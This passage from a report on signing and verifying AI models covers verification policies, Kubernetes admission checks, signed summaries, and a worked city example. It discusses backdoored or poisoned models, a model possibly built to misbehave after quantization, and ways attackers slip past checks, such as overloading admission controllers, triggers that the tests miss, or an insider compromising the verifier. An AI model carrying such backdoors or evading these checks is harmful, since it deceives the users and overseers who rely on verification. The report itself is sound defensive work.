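In its short section on the benefits for producers, CoSAI makes the claim about immunity and, a paragraph later, tells producers to combine signing with "rigorous testing, validation, and documentation". A producer who followed that advice would have a better defense against a negligence claim than one who relied on the signature.

Signing can also create legal risk instead of removing it. One practitioner interviewed by Kalu and colleagues described a senior executive who has to attest that the company's software is what the company claims it is. The practitioner believed the executive could be sued personally if that statement was false. This is one employee's understanding, not a legal ruling.

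Elsewhere, CoSAI writes that users can "be assured" that a model scored above a threshold if the signed statement includes that result. But under CoSAI's own approach, the signature shows only that the producer claimed the score.

### The case for the supporters

Much of the literature that promotes signing states the limits of signatures. In *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, a post for HiddenLayer, Pearcy (2025) says that users still need to scan signed models. Scanning looks for malicious content, and a signature then shows that the scanned model is the one in use. HiddenLayer sells a model scanner, so this conclusion suits its business, but the reasoning is sound.

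Even this post makes a stronger claim when Pearcy writes that signing proves that a model came from a trusted supplier. The check can show which supplier signed the model, but the user has to decide whether to trust that supplier. The post also describes scanning as a way to know whether a model contains malicious code or vulnerabilities, without mentioning that a scanner can miss them.

Supporters also have a good argument that signatures can make models safer over time. CoSAI expects producers with better security practices to earn more trust and a larger share of the market, because users can reliably tell who produced each model. Without signatures, a producer could blame its own faulty model on tampering, or lose customers over someone else's fake.

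This works only if customers check signatures, and the interviews suggest that few do. Customers also have to learn about failures, and a well-hidden backdoor may never be discovered.

### Government guidance and laws

Official texts are generally clearer on this point, because they list protection against tampering separately from testing. In May 2025, US security agencies and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published voluntary guidance called *AI Data Security*. It recommends digital signatures for datasets and each later revision, so organizations can detect unauthorized changes. It treats poisoned data as a separate risk, with its own defenses, and warns against assuming that datasets collected from the web are free of malicious content.

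The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses models more directly in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), which is also voluntary. NIST recommends that developers provide digests or signatures for their models, and that organizations acquiring a model verify its integrity and provenance and also scan and test it before use. The recommendation to scan and test implies that NIST does not assume an intact model is safe.

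Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which is binding, applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its risks. They must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties are separate, so a provider that protects its weights perfectly must still evaluate the model. The article doesn't specifically require a signature.

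An Illinois law explicitly requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to protect their weights against tampering, as well as theft and unauthorized access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The governor signed the law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Nee describes it as imposing safety, transparency and cybersecurity obligations, and protecting weights is a cybersecurity obligation.

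A signature could help a developer detect tampering under the Illinois law, but it would not help prevent theft, because a stolen copy verifies just like the original. A developer could also fully meet the requirement and still release a model with a backdoor, if the backdoor came from the developer's own training data.

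## Deployed policies: what verifiers require beyond a valid signature

A rule that accepts any model with a valid signature excludes almost nobody, because anyone with a suitable account can sign any files, as Red Hat's readers did when they signed IBM's model. The rule rejects only unsigned files and files changed after signing.

A verifier needs a verification policy, a set of rules for which signers, claims and versions to accept. The smallest useful policy specifies one signer. IBM's command for verifying Granite models specifies both the expected account and the login service, at an IBM address, that must have confirmed it. If the policy allowed any login service, one that didn't check identities carefully could let a stranger sign under IBM's account name.

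Small details can break such a rule. IBM's page gives the account name with capital letters in the command but without them in the text above it, so a case-sensitive tool would accept only one of the two. IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change.

### How a verifier learns whose signature to expect

A Granite user reads the expected account on IBM's website, which is safer than copying it from the download page. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verifying software describes three general ways to learn what to expect from a package, and all three could work for models.

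With trust on first use, the verifier accepts the first version of a model, records who signed it, and raises an alarm if a later version has a different signer. This catches a stranger who takes over the model's page after the first version. But if the first version was a fake, the verifier will accept later versions signed by the attacker and raise an alarm about the genuine model.

The producer can instead tell verifiers what values to expect. SLSA advises doing this over an authenticated channel and preventing any single intruder from changing those values, for example by requiring two people to approve each change.

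A package's name can also identify where the package should come from. In the Go programming language, the name is the address of the package's source code, so no one has to maintain a separate list matching packages to sources. A model hub could similarly tie each model's name to one signing account, but an attacker who compromised the hub could then change the account.

Users of Linux distributions don't have to make this choice. Debian builds programs on its own machines from source code that a vetted group uploads, then signs the result. According to Nesbitt, any package its installer accepts is therefore one Debian built. Model hubs accept uploads from anyone, so signing them all with a single key could not provide the same assurance.

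An expected name can also pass to someone else. Nesbitt reports that npm's trusted publishing identified a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number, so permission to publish depended on who held the name. npm now cancels such settings if they are not validated within 48 hours. A model policy has the same weakness if it names an account that the owner could give up and a stranger could then register.

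### A policy rule by rule

Each rule in this table stops an attack that a bare signature check can miss. None of the rules is enough alone.

| Rule | Attack it stops | Attack that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| One named account must have signed this model | A stranger retrains the model and signs it | A thief signs with the right account |
| The manifest must list every file in the folder | Someone adds an unsigned script | A wrapper from another source rewrites the replies |
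| Only approved file formats, with no pickle files | A weights file runs a program when it loads | The weights contain a backdoor |
| The version must be at least the stated minimum | A mirror offers a withdrawn version | The newest version contains a backdoor |
| Named parties must have signed the test report and conversion record | A publisher vouches for its own test scores | The named laboratory signs a false score |
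| The tests must cover the exact digest to be deployed | A conversion misbehaves although the original passed | A backdoor has a trigger that the tests don't include |
| If any rule fails, the model doesn't load | An attacker deletes the signature, hoping staff will ignore a warning | An intruder with administrator rights turns the check off |

CoSAI tells verifiers to check the signer's identity against the policy before checking the files. This order also saves time, because verifiers don't need to hash the files if the policy rejects the signer. Hashing the largest model in Meiklejohn and colleagues' test took over half an hour.

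Each model should have its own signer rule. If a company keeps one list of trusted signers for all its models, an attacker who takes over any account on the list can replace any of those models.

To enforce the version rule, the company can keep its own list of approved digests and their version numbers, or use signed update information like TUF's.

The attestation rule has to state which party may make which claim. In SLSA's example settings, the verifier trusts one build service only up to Level 2, even though the service claims Level 3. A model policy could likewise accept a converter's account of how it made a file but not the safety scores it reports. SLSA also recommends rejecting provenance that contains unrecognized parameters. In a conversion record, an unrecognized option might change how the weights are rounded.

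### Checks in Kubernetes clusters

Kubernetes is a widely used system for running programs on a group of machines, called a cluster. Each program is packaged with the files it needs in a container image and runs in a unit called a pod. An admission controller is a program that allows or refuses requests to create pods, so it can enforce a verification policy without relying on staff to run a command.

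*AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) demonstrated such a policy for models packaged as images in a cluster with no outside connection. An ordinary policy for the admission controller Kyverno required each model to come from the cluster's internal store, be identified by digest, and carry the operator's signature. Mikhalev added a requirement for a signed bill of materials that declares either an Apache 2.0 or an MIT license.

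In a run on October 18, 2026, the cluster admitted one of seven test pods and refused the other six, each under the rule it was built to break. One refused model was unsigned, another was signed with an untrusted key, and a third had no bill of materials. A fourth was signed with the operator's own trusted key and would have passed a signature check alone, but the cluster refused it because its bill of materials listed version 3 of the GPL, a license the site doesn't allow.

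Mikhalev designed both the policy and the test cases, so the results show that the rules work as written, but not that they withstand an attacker. The license rule also depends on an accurate bill of materials. Because the operator signs both the model and the bill, the rule helps protect against mistakes, such as signing the wrong model or overlooking a license change, but not against a dishonest operator. The same mechanism could require a signed test report instead of a license.

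Another tool checks OMS signatures on models directly. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an early version, which adds a check before the program that uses the model starts. If the check fails, the pod doesn't start. The user must enter the exact signing account and login provider. However, the tool checks only pods that carry a certain label when they are created, so if someone forgets the label, the model isn't checked. The early version also allowed only one set of rules in each namespace, a division of the cluster, which is awkward for a team whose models come from several signers.

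Block's *Kube-Policies BinauthZ* describes how the payments company applies a similar policy to ordinary container images in production. Each rule specifies which key must have signed images whose addresses match a given pattern. Policies can also use signed details such as the source branch. If the controller doesn't finish checking all the images in a request within 10 seconds, the cluster refuses the pod.

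To meet this limit, Block checks images in parallel and caches results for up to an hour. The controller caches the result when an image is unsigned, but not when the check fails because of a network error, so that check can be retried. Caching approvals avoids many repeated checks when hundreds of pods use the same image, but it might also let a pod start shortly after Block has stopped trusting the key that signed its image.

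Ten seconds is too short to hash a large model. An admission controller could check the signature on the manifest, which takes milliseconds, and leave the hashing to the program that downloads the files. Sigstore is exploring a way to package models like container images so that a cluster can verify the signed manifest before it has the full model.

### Letting somebody else do the checking

Checking several kinds of evidence for every model is a lot of work. The Kubernetes project had this problem with its own container images, which it has signed since version 1.24. Kubernetes' *One Signed Answer* (2026) explains that the signature shows only that an image went through the official release process. Few users checked how an image was built, which also required knowing who builds it, which identity signs its provenance, and which builder and source repository to expect.

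According to Kubernetes' instructions for users, the project now does the check itself when it publishes an image and signs the result as a verification summary attestation. This is a signed statement that a named verifier examined an artifact under a particular policy and that the artifact passed or failed. Google Cloud publishes such summaries for the operating system images in its own Kubernetes service.

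A summary needs careful checking too. SLSA's *Verification summary* specification requires the user to confirm that:

- a trusted key signed the summary, and the key belongs to the verifier it names
- the digest is that of the artifact in hand
- the summary uses the expected format
- the summary was issued for the expected artifact address
- the result is a pass, at the level the user requires

The last check matters because a pass can mean very little. For Kubernetes releases since version 1.38.0-beta.0, the summary guarantees only SLSA Level 1 or higher. The malicious TanStack packages had Level 2 provenance, which exceeds that minimum.

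A company could use the same format for models. Its security team would check the signer, conversion record and test report once, then sign a summary for the model's digest. Each server would need to check only that summary. The servers would depend entirely on the team's judgment and its key. SLSA warns that a summary gives no protection if an insider compromises the verifier.

Summaries also omit the underlying evidence. The SLSA specification lists this as an advantage for producers who want to keep a supplier's name confidential, but it prevents users from repeating the check. When the producer is also the verifier, as with Google's images, the user saves effort but gets no independent assessment. A summary's signature also remains valid after someone finds a backdoor in the model. The specification makes the time of the check optional, so a cautious user would require a recent date.

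An independent rebuilder repeats the build on its own machines instead of examining documents. SLSA notes that users can also download the rebuilder's copy in place of the original, which protects them from a compromised build system like TanStack's. These users must trust the rebuilder's honesty and security instead of the publisher's build system. Comparing the two copies is safer, because an attacker would have to alter both in the same way.

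For models, rebuilding is practical for some quantized files but rarely for training.

### Cost, exceptions and unsigned models

Strict policies are hard to set up and can stop good models from running. Nesbitt cites a study of 1,523 discussions about SLSA on GitHub, which found that complex implementation and unclear communication were the main obstacles to adoption. Errors also add up across rules. If each of six rules wrongly rejects 1% of good releases, independently of the others, the policy as a whole rejects

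1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9%

of them. A team that has to investigate every rejection may decide to turn the policy off.

A strict policy can stop working unnoticed even if nobody deletes any of its rules. The *Kyverno End User Threat Model and Hardening Guide* (2026), by the security company ControlPlane and CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kyverno, describes several ways this can happen. For example, teams often start in audit mode, which records violations without blocking anything, and may forget to change the setting. The guide analyzes possible failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

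Another setting determines what the cluster does when the admission controller doesn't respond. If the cluster lets pods start anyway, an attacker can overload the controller and then run an unsigned image. If the cluster refuses them, a fault in the controller can block new pods across the cluster. ControlPlane and CNCF recommend refusing them in production and running three copies of each controller to make an outage less likely.

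Almost every policy needs some exceptions. SLSA gives the example of a program's compiler, which was built by another compiler, and so on back to tools with no provenance. But exceptions tend to grow, and they can hide problems. In Kyverno, reports list a pod covered by an exception as skipped instead of failed, and one setting makes them list it as passed. A flaw disclosed in 2024 let users who could create exceptions in one part of a cluster escape rules in others. ControlPlane and CNCF advise that a central team review each exception, keep it narrow and give it an end date.

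Unsigned models are the hardest exception to avoid, because most models on public hubs have no signature. CoSAI expects organizations to need a fallback for partners whose signing is less advanced, but leaves the details to each organization. An organization can, for example, scan and test an unsigned model, then sign the approved copy with its own key. Its servers can then refuse any model without that signature. The signature makes later changes to the copy detectable, but it doesn't establish who made the model, and the organization may have approved a fake. The approval record should therefore state that the original was unsigned.

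### One policy applied to three releases

Suppose a city government wants a language model to draft replies to residents. To save money it plans to run a 4-bit GGUF file that an outside converter made from a well-known developer's model. The city adopts this policy:

1. The converter's named account must have signed the release, and the developer's must have signed the original.
2. The manifest must list every file, and the release may contain only GGUF and plain text files.
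3. The original must be version 2 or later, because version 1 had a backdoor.
4. The converter must sign a record of the conversion, and a rebuilder that the city has chosen must sign the result of repeating it.
5. City staff must test the exact file with the settings they will use. It must refuse at least 380 of 400 harmful requests.
6. A release that breaks a rule doesn't load. The one exception is a rebuild that gives a different file, which goes to the security team because honest conversions can differ.

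The converter offers three releases over the year. All the numbers are invented:

| Check | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signatures valid, from the expected accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Files and formats permitted | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version of the original | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Conversion record signed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebuilder got the same file | Yes | Yes | No, 120 of 339 tensors differ |
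| Harmful requests refused, out of 400 | 391 | 311 | 389 |
| Decision | Load | Refuse | Security team decides |

The March release passes. It could still have a backdoor that none of the 400 requests triggers, so staff read every draft before sending it.

The June release fails even though every signature is valid and the rebuilder confirmed that the conversion was faithful. The original model refused 390 of the same requests. Ordinary rounding may have weakened the refusals, or somebody may have designed the original to misbehave after quantization. The city doesn't have to find out which before rejecting the file, but it should report the failure to the developer and the converter.

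The September release needs human judgment. The security team learns that the converter used an x86 processor and the rebuilder an ARM one, which could explain the different tensors. The tensors could also differ because someone deliberately edited them, and a good test score doesn't rule that out. The city still has the March release, so it can wait while the rebuilder repeats the conversion on an x86 machine with the converter's settings.

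If the files then match, the city can load the September release. If they still differ, the safest choice is for the city to convert the developer's signed original. That would produce a file with a new digest, and staff would have to run the 400 requests again.
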